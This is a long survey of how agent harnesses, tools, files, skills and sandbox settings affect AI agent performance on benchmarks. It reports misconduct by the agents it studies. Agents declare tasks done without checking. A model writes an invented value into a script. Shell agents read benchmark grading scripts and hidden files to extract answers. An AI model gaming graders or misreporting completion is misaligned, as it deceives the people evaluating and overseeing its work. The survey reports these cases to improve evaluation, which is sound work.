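A repair that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes the library's test but will be wrong in 2100, which is not a leap year. A repair that returns two for the dates in the test also passes. Adding more dates would expose both mistakes only if someone chose the right ones.

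The program that counts fines has no test. It counts every loan where the charge and the delay disagree, so it would include fines that a librarian had reduced by hand. The code would run correctly but count something slightly different from what the developer asked for. If the agent looks up some of the 20 printed examples, it may notice the problem.

A printed number also does not show where it came from. In Patel and colleagues' tests, the functions only returned the arguments they received. When one call depended on the result of another, the model worked out the intermediate value from its own knowledge and wrote it into the script. Outside a benchmark, a script could print an invented value in the same way, so a reviewer needs to see the code as well as its output.

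A success message from another system can mislead too. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, and Bechard's team asked agents to do this. The server returned a success code to the shell agent, but the switch never took effect because it depended on information stored in the browser. Reading the result back from the system gives stronger evidence than the response to the request, but may still miss side effects. The study's automatic checks confirmed that the requested change existed, but not that everything else had stayed the same. A separate audit found that unintended changes were rare.

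Some testing software can report success when it has found no tests to run. To guard against this in their repair tasks, Yang, Yu and Desell added the grading tests only after the agent had stopped, discarded any changes it had made to those test files, and counted the attempt as a failure if the software found no tests.

An agent also has to decide to check its work. Mak and colleagues used a language model to classify failures. They found that shell agents on TheAgentCompany most often failed by declaring a task complete without verifying it, even though the agents could run commands to check.

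### Narrow tools and the general shell

The main argument for narrow tools is control. A harness can easily validate a call to `get_loans` because its only field is a page number between 0 and 99. The log then shows which pages the agent read. If the developer provides no tool for changing loans, the agent can't change them through its tools. Zhou and colleagues describe protocols such as MCP as machine-readable contracts that cover both how an agent calls a tool and what it may do. An MCP tool can also pause mid-call for the user to confirm a destructive action, as Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) explains.

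A shell command is much harder to judge from its text. The line `python update.py` looks the same whether the script corrects one fine or deletes every fine. Developers therefore control a shell mostly through the sandbox and the account's permissions, with command filters and approval prompts as additional checks.

Programmatic tool calling keeps some of the control that narrow tools offer. Anthropic's service still sends each tool request to the harness separately and labels it with the program run that made it, so the developer can log or refuse individual calls. However, the service does not support programmatic calls to tools in strict mode, which requires the model's arguments to match a declared format. A program can also repeat a permitted action many times before the model sees any result. If the library offered a `waive_fine` tool, one wrong condition in a loop could cancel thousands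 of fines through individually valid calls. A limit on the number of calls would reduce that risk.

The argument for giving agents a shell is that no designer can foresee every task. Bechard and colleagues asked agents to order an iPad through ServiceNow. The agent with predefined tools found the product but had no tool for placing an order, so it created a support ticket and failed the task. The agent with a shell sent badly formatted requests and tried wrong addresses, but used the error messages to correct its mistakes and completed the order.

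Designers can make tools more general, but they lose some control. Anthropic recommends tools that match what a user wants to achieve, such as creating an issue from a discussion thread, over a separate tool for every technical step. For services with hundreds of operations, it suggests a tool that accepts code. The internet company Cloudflare covers about 2,500 operations with two tools, one for searching and one for running code, whose definitions take up about 1,000 tokens. A harness that checks only the name of such a tool can't determine much about what a call will do, so restrictions have to come from the sandbox and the account the tool uses.

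The same flexibility lets agents take unintended shortcuts. While Mak's team was developing its experiment, agents with a shell extracted answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts and read the files behind simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. The team blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the files before the runs it reported.

Mak and colleagues recommend giving an agent a shell when developers can isolate the agent, and having it write programs that call a fixed list of tools when security or compliance rules require such a list. The library agent could use both. It needs a shell to repair and test the function, but it can count the affected fines with a program that calls a read-only `get_loans` tool.

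## Files as the agent's working memory

The program that counted the library's fines kept 10,000 loan records out of the prompt, but those records disappeared from the computer's memory when it ended. If the program saves its results to a file, the agent can return to them later, even after compaction has removed the original output from the prompt. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information in an agent's context window, at most about a million tokens, from the far larger amount the agent can reach through its tools.

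An agent usually retrieves this material by listing a folder, searching its files for a word or pattern, and then reading the lines around a match. In the library project, a search for `days_late` might find it on line 212 of `fines.py`, and the model can then read lines 200 to 230. The reading tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) takes a starting line and a maximum number of lines, which is 2,000 by default. The harness also records when the model read each file and rejects an edit if the file has changed since then. Otherwise, the model could overwrite a correction the developer had just made.

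Zhou and colleagues compare external memory to a shopping list, which replaces recall with recognition. The model doesn't have to remember the code, but it must still recognize the right file name or think of the right search term. A search for "overdue" finds nothing if the code uses "late".

Shortened copies of files can cause edits to fail, because many editing tools replace a passage only if the model quotes it exactly. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) describes a model that tried to rewrite a line that existed only in the compressed version. A summary can help an agent choose a file, but the agent needs the original text to edit it.

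### Four uses of files

Input data is the material the agent works on, such as a spreadsheet or a folder of reports. For structured data, Xu and colleagues suggest storing it in a SQLite database and describing the tables and columns in the prompt, so that the model can retrieve only the rows it needs.

Intermediate results are files the agent creates during a task, such as a list of affected loans or a script it will run again. They save it from repeating work within that task.

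Notes for later sessions record the state of unfinished work, so the agent has to update them whenever that state changes.

Some files hold instructions that apply to many tasks. AGENTS.md is a file in a project's repository that gives coding agents commands and conventions to follow, and Claude Code uses a similar file called CLAUDE.md. These files are usually short. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found a median of 485 words for Claude Code and 535 for GitHub Copilot. Some harnesses load them in stages. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, Mistral Vibe puts the main AGENTS.md in the prompt and adds a subfolder's AGENTS.md only when the agent reads something in that subfolder.

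A skill is a folder of instructions for one type of task, together with any scripts or reference material the task needs.

### How an agent finds and loads a skill

The library's developer could turn the work on fines into a skill:

```
fine-audit/
    SKILL.md           name, description and instructions
    count_fines.py     script that compares fines with dates
    loan_fields.md     meaning of each field in a loan record
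```

The description at the top of `SKILL.md` might read "Find loans whose fine does not match the dates." Xu and colleagues explain that OpenAI's hosted service first fetches the skill's name and description, then copies its folder into the container and adds the name, description and location to the prompt. If the model judges the skill relevant, it opens the instructions with a shell command and runs the script when needed.

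This arrangement saves space. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the median instruction file among the public skills they downloaded was about 1,200 tokens long. A hundred files of that length would take up 120,000 tokens, while a hundred 50-token descriptions would take up 5,000.

The disadvantage is that the model has to choose a skill from its description. In an experiment that *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reviews, selection accuracy was 96% to 98% with 16 or 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Large libraries therefore need a search system. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) reports that when the whole library was listed, average token use rose from 1.93 million to 5.84 million as the library grew from 500 to 2,000 skills. With search, it stayed at about 1.1 to 1.4 million.

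Search also misses skills. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (Kolluru and Sportsman, 2026) reports that a search system tested on 690 skills returned the right one among its top five results for 73.5% of queries.

### A task that spans two sessions

Suppose the developer asks the library agent to report how many fines the leap-year bug affected in each year. The developer adds two rules: do not change the loan records, and leave out fines that a librarian reduced by hand. In the first session, the agent corrects the function and starts counting, but two pages of loan records time out. Before the developer stops for the day, the agent saves its partial results and writes these notes:

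```
TASK: count the fines affected by the leap-year bug, by year
RULES (from the developer):
    do not change the loan records
    leave out fines that a librarian reduced by hand
DONE:
    function corrected, tests passed
    affected.csv lists affected fines from 98 of 100 pages
LEFT:
    read pages 41 and 77, which timed out
    remove hand-reduced fines ("reduced_by" is filled in)
    count by year
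TO CONTINUE: python count_fines.py --pages 41,77
```

The second session begins with an empty history and a new container. The notes, the script and the partial results must therefore be stored somewhere that outlasts the first container, and the new prompt must tell the agent where to find them. Each missing fact would lead to a different mistake:

| Missing from the notes | Likely result in the second session |
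|---|---|
| The developer's rules | The agent "corrects" the loan records or counts reduced fines |
| 98 of 100 pages | It reports a partial count as complete |
| The numbers of the two pages | It reads all 100 pages again |
| The meaning of `reduced_by` | It has to investigate the database again, or guesses |

The agent does not need the note that the tests passed, since it can run them again, or a copy of the function, since the code is in the repository. But it cannot recover the developer's rules from any file in the project, which is also the case after compaction.

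### Tests of repository instruction files

In controlled tests, AGENTS.md files have had little effect on whether agents complete their tasks. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four coding agents with and without the files. On 300 SWE-bench tasks, agent-generated files lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 0.5 percentage points and raised costs by 20%. On 138 tasks from 12 less-known projects, agent-generated files lowered the share by 2 points and raised costs by 23%, while files written by the projects' own developers raised the share by 2.4 points and costs by up to 19%. None of these changes in the share of tasks solved was statistically significant.

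The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. Overviews of the project did not help them reach the relevant code sooner. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, used some of its steps to look for and reread instruction files that were already in its prompt.

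Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that AGENTS.md files made Codex faster. On 124 code changes of at most 100 lines each, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. They did not test whether the code was correct. Median input tokens rose slightly, so the faster runs were not necessarily cheaper.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and Codex on tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts without the project's context file and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. The study had at most 17 tasks per agent, so it would often have missed even a large effect. The individual failures are more informative. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried only after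 a failure. Khatri concludes that the agents that came close to passing lacked programming skill more than information about the project.

One file, which warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, did change how an agent worked. Claude Code ran the suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This comparison covers only five tasks, but it fits the finding of Gloaguen and colleagues that agents follow specific instructions and gain little from general descriptions. All of their tasks, and all of Khatri's, were in Python, which models know well. Instruction files may help more with less common languages and tools.

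### Tests of skills

Well-chosen skills have produced larger gains. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks in eight fields. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was larger in natural science (28.8 points) than in software engineering (11.6 points), probably because models already know more of the procedures programmers use.

Compact skills added 19.0 points and standard-length skills added 21.5, but comprehensive documentation added only 0.7. Results fell on 13 tasks, sometimes because the skill prescribed an elaborate procedure when a simpler one would have worked. The researchers also asked three of the agents to write their own skills before starting. These agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills at all. Some never opened the skills they had written, and others followed instructions that were wrong but stated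 confidently.

The average gain is probably larger than a typical user would see, because people had selected skills for each task and the researchers had rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, removed the first of these advantages step by step, using 84 tasks from the same benchmark. The pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

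| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The task's own skills, with the agent choosing | 51.2% |
| The task's own skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| Search of about 34,000 skills, including the task's own | 40.1% |
| The same search without the task's own skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Much of the loss came before any search. When Claude could choose which skills to load, it loaded all of the task's skills in 49% of runs, and in 31% when distracting skills were present. Searching added further losses. The best method, which let the agent revise its queries and combine keywords with similarity of meaning, placed 65.5% of the right skills in the top five results, compared with 26.6% for keywords alone.

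Two open models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored one or two points lower with the skills from the hardest search than with no skills. Those differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the skills helped.

Adapting skills to the task recovered some of the gain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of general computing tasks that comes without skills, Claude's pass rate rose from 57.7% to 65.5% when it searched for skills and revised them for the task.

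### Complete logs and selective notes

When an agent writes notes, it has to guess what will matter later. Fox and colleagues tested whether it helps to have the harness keep a full log, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games whose rules a player has to discover. The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human's. The baseline agent had a shell and could write its own notes. In the other version, the harness also appended every action and the resulting board to a log file. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it.

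The log preserved details whose importance became clear only later. In one game, the agent wrote a simulator based on its theory of the rules, replayed the logged actions through it, and compared the predicted boards with the recorded ones. When they differed, it revised the theory. A summary of earlier moves would not have contained enough detail for this check. The log helped little in games where the current board already revealed most of the rules.

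The agent also needed suitable tools to use the log, which in some games grew to more than 320,000 lines:

| Tools available with the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

With reading alone, the agent scored no higher than the baseline, which had all the tools but no log.

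Fox and colleagues also measured the value of the agent's own notes by deleting its working files after every model call. This lowered the score from 24.0% to 19.9% when the agent had no log, but barely changed it when the agent had one. The notes therefore helped when there was no log, though much less than the log did.

In NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, the harness kept the log across five successive games. The average best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. But games suit this approach because each action produces a clearly defined result that a program can parse. A log of emails and meetings would be harder to search with code.

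### Stale notes

A complete record keeps outdated facts alongside current ones. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) studied this problem in simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. A user gave the agent a fact in one session, changed it in another, and in a third asked for a task that needed the latest value. The memory systems placed text directly in the prompt instead of having the agent search files, but files can contain the same mix of old and new facts.

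Without memory, the agents completed almost none of these tasks. Across three models, systems that retrieved passages by similarity of meaning completed between 30% and 95%, depending on the model and the subject. They often returned the old and new values together without marking which was newer. Systems that rewrote a summary after each session completed 80% to 100%, and those that stored facts separately and replaced old values completed 70% to 100%. Full transcripts in chronological order reached 100% but were the most expensive.

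This is consistent with the results with game logs, because Fox's team numbered every action and a program could find the latest one. A practical compromise is to keep a dated record of events and a separate page of current facts that the agent rewrites. In the library notes, loan numbers would also be safer than page numbers, because page 41 may contain different records the next day if new loans arrive overnight.

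Agents also sometimes fail to act on correct notes. In the first round of tests, with GPT-4.1 mini, similarity search returned the latest value in 55 tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes quoted the agreed refund correctly and then declined to pay it, because the only evidence for the amount was the customer's own messages. That caution may be right for a real company, and it is also a reason to record who supplied a fact, as the library notes do with the developer's rules.

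*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent reorganize its notes while the harness preserves the original evidence and checks the references to it. These checks can't establish that a note is correct or complete.

### Recursive language models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, apply the same approach to the prompt itself. A recursive language model treats a long input as an object that the model examines with code:

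1. The harness stores the input as a variable in a running Python session.
2. The model receives a short description of the variable, including its length, its opening words and how to access the rest.
3. The model writes code that searches or divides the input. The harness runs the code and returns only a short part of anything it prints.
4. The code can also call a language model on any piece of the input and store the answer in another variable.
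5. The process ends when the code puts the final answer in a designated variable.

The fourth step handles work that ordinary code cannot do. Suppose the library has 5,000 letters and wants to find those that dispute a charge. A search for "fine" misses "you billed me for a book I returned on time" and includes "we had a fine afternoon". The model can write a loop instead:

```
disputes = []
for letter in letters:
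    answer = ask_model("Does this letter dispute a charge? Answer yes or no.", letter)
    if answer == "yes":
        disputes.append(letter)
```

A few lines of code start 5,000 model calls, and the main model never has to read all the letters. But the number of calls can grow quickly. Comparing every pair of letters would take 5,000 × 4,999 / 2, or about 12.5 million calls.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the code. CodeQA asks questions about a code repository. BrowseComp-Plus requires facts from several of 1,000 documents, which together contain 6 to 11 million tokens. OOLONG requires the model to classify and count nearly every line of its input, and OOLONG-Pairs to compare nearly every pair. The scores, in percent, were:

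| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the input in its prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Input as a variable, no model calls from code | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
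| Recursive model, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tests, OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did about as well as the recursive models when the input was in a file. When the input was in the prompt, it scored 18% and 0%, because many inputs were too long for the context window. Most of the gain on these tests therefore came from moving the input out of the prompt.

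Storing the input as a variable can help even when the input fits easily in the context window. On OOLONG-Pairs, whose inputs are about 32,000 tokens long, GPT-5 scored almost zero when it read them directly. It did better with the input stored as a variable, even without further model calls, perhaps because the code could build a long answer that the model would otherwise have had to write out. Each additional level of calls raised the score further. The test has only 20 questions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

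Recursion can also make results worse. Qwen3-Coder scored 66% on CodeQA without model calls from code and 44% with up to three levels of calls, because it often wrote invalid code and the errors spread through the nested calls. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) keeps the input in a variable but makes these calls optional.

Dividing a problem badly does similar damage. On a set of long reasoning problems, the recursive method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and its computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, the scores in both subjects rose above those of GPT-5.2 alone.

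## What a computer adds to a model's results

Most of the tests described so far involved programming or office work, which a model can hardly do without a computer. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a computer also helps with problems that a model can answer directly in text, such as competition math questions. They called their method LLM-in-Sandbox.

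### Seven models with and without a computer

The computer was a Linux container with Python, a few scientific libraries and internet access. The model had one tool to run shell commands, one to view and edit files, and one to end the task. It could take up to 100 turns and wrote its answer to a file. For comparison, the same model answered the same problem in a single response without tools.

The problems came from six fields outside programming:

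- Mathematics: 30 problems from a 2025 American competition, with 16 attempts at each
- Physics: 650 undergraduate problems
- Chemistry: 450 multiple-choice questions
- Biomedicine: 500 multiple-choice questions that call for expert medical knowledge
- Long documents: 100 questions about sets of documents averaging 100,000 tokens, with four attempts at each
- Instruction following: 300 requests with exact constraints that a program can check

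The table gives the change in each model's score, in percentage points, when it had the computer.

| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
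| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Scores rose in 34 of the 42 cases and fell in eight. Some of the losses were as large as the gains. GPT-5's score fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine, and MiniMax-M2's fell from 73.0% to 61.3% in instruction following.

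Only Claude and DeepSeek improved in all six fields, although Cheng and colleagues write that strong models made "consistent performance gains across all evaluated domains". Their claim is also partly circular, because the paper defines strong models as those that do better with the sandbox. In practice it counts every model except Qwen3-4B as strong, and those six did worse with the sandbox in four of 36 cases. Some of the gains are too small to mean much. GPT-5's half-point gain in chemistry amounts to two more correct answers out of 450.

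The computer raised the average score of the same six models by 8.2 points in mathematics, about 5 each in physics and instruction following, 4.3 in chemistry and 2.0 on long documents. The average fell by 0.4 points in biomedicine. More than half of the chemistry gain came from MiniMax-M2 alone.

The computer helped most where a program could do part of the work. In mathematics, 43% of the strong models' turns involved numerical computation. One instruction-following task required three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. The sentences in the model's first attempt had 90, 95 and 91 characters, and two contained "the". The model then wrote a program that combined sentence parts and found 363 sets that met both conditions.

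Medical questions usually require less calculation. The comparison changed the model's instructions as well as its tools, and the instructions may also have hurt its results. The standard system prompt, which the researchers adjusted slightly for each field, required the model to write and run code and forbade it to write an answer such as "A" directly into the program. A model that already knew the right diagnosis would still have had to derive it through code.

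Qwen3-4B had the more basic problem of rarely handling files or running computations. Each activity made up only 2.9% of its turns, while the other models averaged 21.1% for files and 12.5% for computations. Yet Qwen3-4B took an average of 23.7 turns per task, nearly twice as many as the other models.

### Documents in files and documents in the prompt

In the long-document test, the agents found the documents in files. Cheng's team also ran a version in which the agents had the same computer but received the documents in the prompt. Together with the scores without a computer, this gives three conditions, in percent:

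| Model | No computer, documents in prompt | Computer, documents in prompt | Computer, documents in files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.5 | 11.9 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8 | 16.8 | 63.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 58.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 60.3 | 51.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24.6 | 30.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Average | 47.6 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

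Agents with a computer scored 14 points higher on average when the documents were in files than when they were in the prompt. Almost all of that difference comes from Claude and DeepSeek, whose scores fell sharply when the documents were in the prompt. For the other five models, the average difference was 0.2 points. Claude had no trouble with the same documents when it had no computer, and reading them from files raised that score by only 1.3 points. The relevant averages for deciding whether to give a model a computer for this kind of reading are 47.6% and 49.6%.

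A token limit may explain the collapse. The harness capped each long-document run at 131,072 tokens, counting the prompt, the model's output and the tool results. Documents of 100,000 tokens left about 31,000 for everything else, and a model that reasons at length can use that up before it answers. Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The clearer benefit of files was lower token use. Qwen3-Coder used 102,900 tokens per question without a computer and 12,900 with files, and scored about the same. DeepSeek's use fell from 90,300 to 25,400. In the other five fields, the computer increased average token use by 17% for MiniMax-M2 and 19% for Kimi K2. DeepSeek used 2.4 times as many tokens and Qwen3-Coder 5.9 times as many.

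Across all six fields, the paper reports savings of 16% to 51%. This range depends on the mix of tasks, since one question in six came with 100,000 tokens of documents. The calculation also counts each token only once, although a harness normally resends the history at every turn. Running the commands took less than 4% of the total time.

### Training a small model to use the computer

Cheng and colleagues then tried to teach Qwen3-4B to use the computer through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The tasks were questions about encyclopedia articles, fiction, news and other general texts. The researchers put the texts in files, sometimes among unrelated ones, so the model had to find the right material. The reward depended on the final answer. The scores before and after training, in percent, were:

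| Field | Before, no computer | Before, computer | After, no computer | After, computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 46.0 | 32.5 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| Physics | 22.9 | 25.6 | 23.0 | 30.3 |
| Chemistry | 56.4 | 49.3 | 57.8 | 63.3 |
| Biomedicine | 10.2 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| Long documents | 8.6 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Instructions | 33.7 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 38.7 |

Training raised the model's mathematics score with the computer by 20.8 points, but 13.5 of those only made up for how much the computer had lowered its score before training. After training, the model scored 2.3 points higher in mathematics with the computer than without it. The change across fields is more convincing, since the untrained model did better with the computer in two of the six fields and the trained model in all six. The average number of turns fell from 23.7 to 7.0.

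The gain did not come from the texts alone. A second copy of the model, trained on the same questions without a computer, scored only 33.1% in mathematics when later given one. A third copy, which trained with the computer but read the texts in its prompt, scored 37.7%. Another copy, which practiced on mathematics problems in the sandbox, scored 51.0%. So searching files for answers about news and fiction prepared the model for computer-aided mathematics at least as well as practicing mathematics did. But the copy that read the texts in its prompt did better in biomedicine and software repair.

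Qwen3-Coder already used the computer well before training and had less to learn. Training raised its long-document score with the computer from 23.9% to 36.1%, but its instruction-following score fell by 2.3 points.

All seven models date from 2025. GPT-5 already scored 97.9% in mathematics with the computer, so newer models have little left to gain on that test. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, lists newer scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Those tools included web search, and compaction allowed runs of up to three million tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from running code. Mak and colleagues also tested newer models, but their baseline for the shell was a fixed set of tools rather than plain text.

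### SWE-agent's interface, part by part

Two agents with the same computer can have very different tools. In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of such differences by changing one part of SWE-agent's interface at a time. With GPT-4 Turbo and the complete interface, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of 300 software repair tasks.

| Change to the interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No editing command, only the shell | 10.3% |
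| Editing command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history instead of the last five results | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

Without the editing command, the agent had to rewrite whole files or use text-replacement commands that didn't show the result. Showing search results one at a time was worse than offering no search commands, because the agent stepped through every match and used up its budget. The syntax check mattered because one failed edit tended to lead to more. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% after one failed edit.

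Chance could account for some of these differences, since a gap of three points is nine tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. The results for the missing editor, the one-at-a-time search and the whole-file viewer are therefore more reliable than the rest.

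The SWE-agent paper also gives two figures for SWE-agent's lead over an agent with a plain shell. The lead is 10.7 points in the introduction, but the shell agent in that comparison had no worked example in its prompt. When it had one, the lead was 7 points.

### Harnesses and current models

Strong models now depend much less on such details. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a shell. They also reran unchanged combinations to measure the effect of chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, as did rerunning the same combination, while switching models changed 26%.

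Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of those tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. In a separate check, Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, and the older Claude Opus 5's score changed by at most one task. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had solved more than 40% fewer tasks without an editor.

With only 45 tasks, the comparison could easily miss a difference of several points. On 445 other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, but OpenCode trailed both by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. In 34 of its attempts, a response reached the maximum length and OpenCode did not ask the model to continue; 33 of these attempts failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

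The choice of harness had a more consistent effect on cost, though the size of the effect also depended on the model. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. One reason is that Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a shorter prompt does not always lower the total cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent because it took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and its history grew with each step.

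Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found a similar pattern on 642 longer repair tasks. The gap between the best and worst of three harnesses was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected older published scores that also fit this pattern. Scores for GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%.

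Strong models can still be sensitive to their harness, though. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), models with higher average scores varied less between seven harnesses on one measure of success, but not on the share of tasks that earned full credit. The largest recent gap is for GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that it scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in the organizers' standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces the higher figure. A large harness effect is plausible, since Fox and colleagues' log of past moves had already helped GPT-5.5 considerably in the same games.

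Large gaps also appear in coding benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Such gaps may reflect setup problems as well as real differences between harnesses. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

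The harness can also affect an agent's behavior. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's rules. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ranked first when a reviewer checked its work (93.6% of cases correct) and last when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's results hardly changed. The ranking is uncertain because each combination of model and harness had only 156 cases.

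### Memory limits and network access

The same model in the same harness can also score differently on different machines. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded these amounts, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's host tolerated short peaks. Under Anthropic's limits, the library agent could write a correct fix and still fail because the test program briefly used too much memory.

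In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, with the same harness, under six settings ranging from strictly enforced limits to no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than with strict ones.

Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount reduced infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate did not change detectably because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether reduced infrastructure failures by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because the agent could now use methods that needed more memory than the limit had allowed.

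On a task that involved fitting a statistical model, some language models first installed a large collection of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, this used up the memory before they had written any solution code. Others did the mathematics with Python's built-in functions and stayed within the limit. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that use economical methods to agents that make good use of memory-intensive tools.

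The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 tasks with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks set the guaranteed amount and the upper limit separately. It also advises readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 points unless both agents ran under the same documented conditions.

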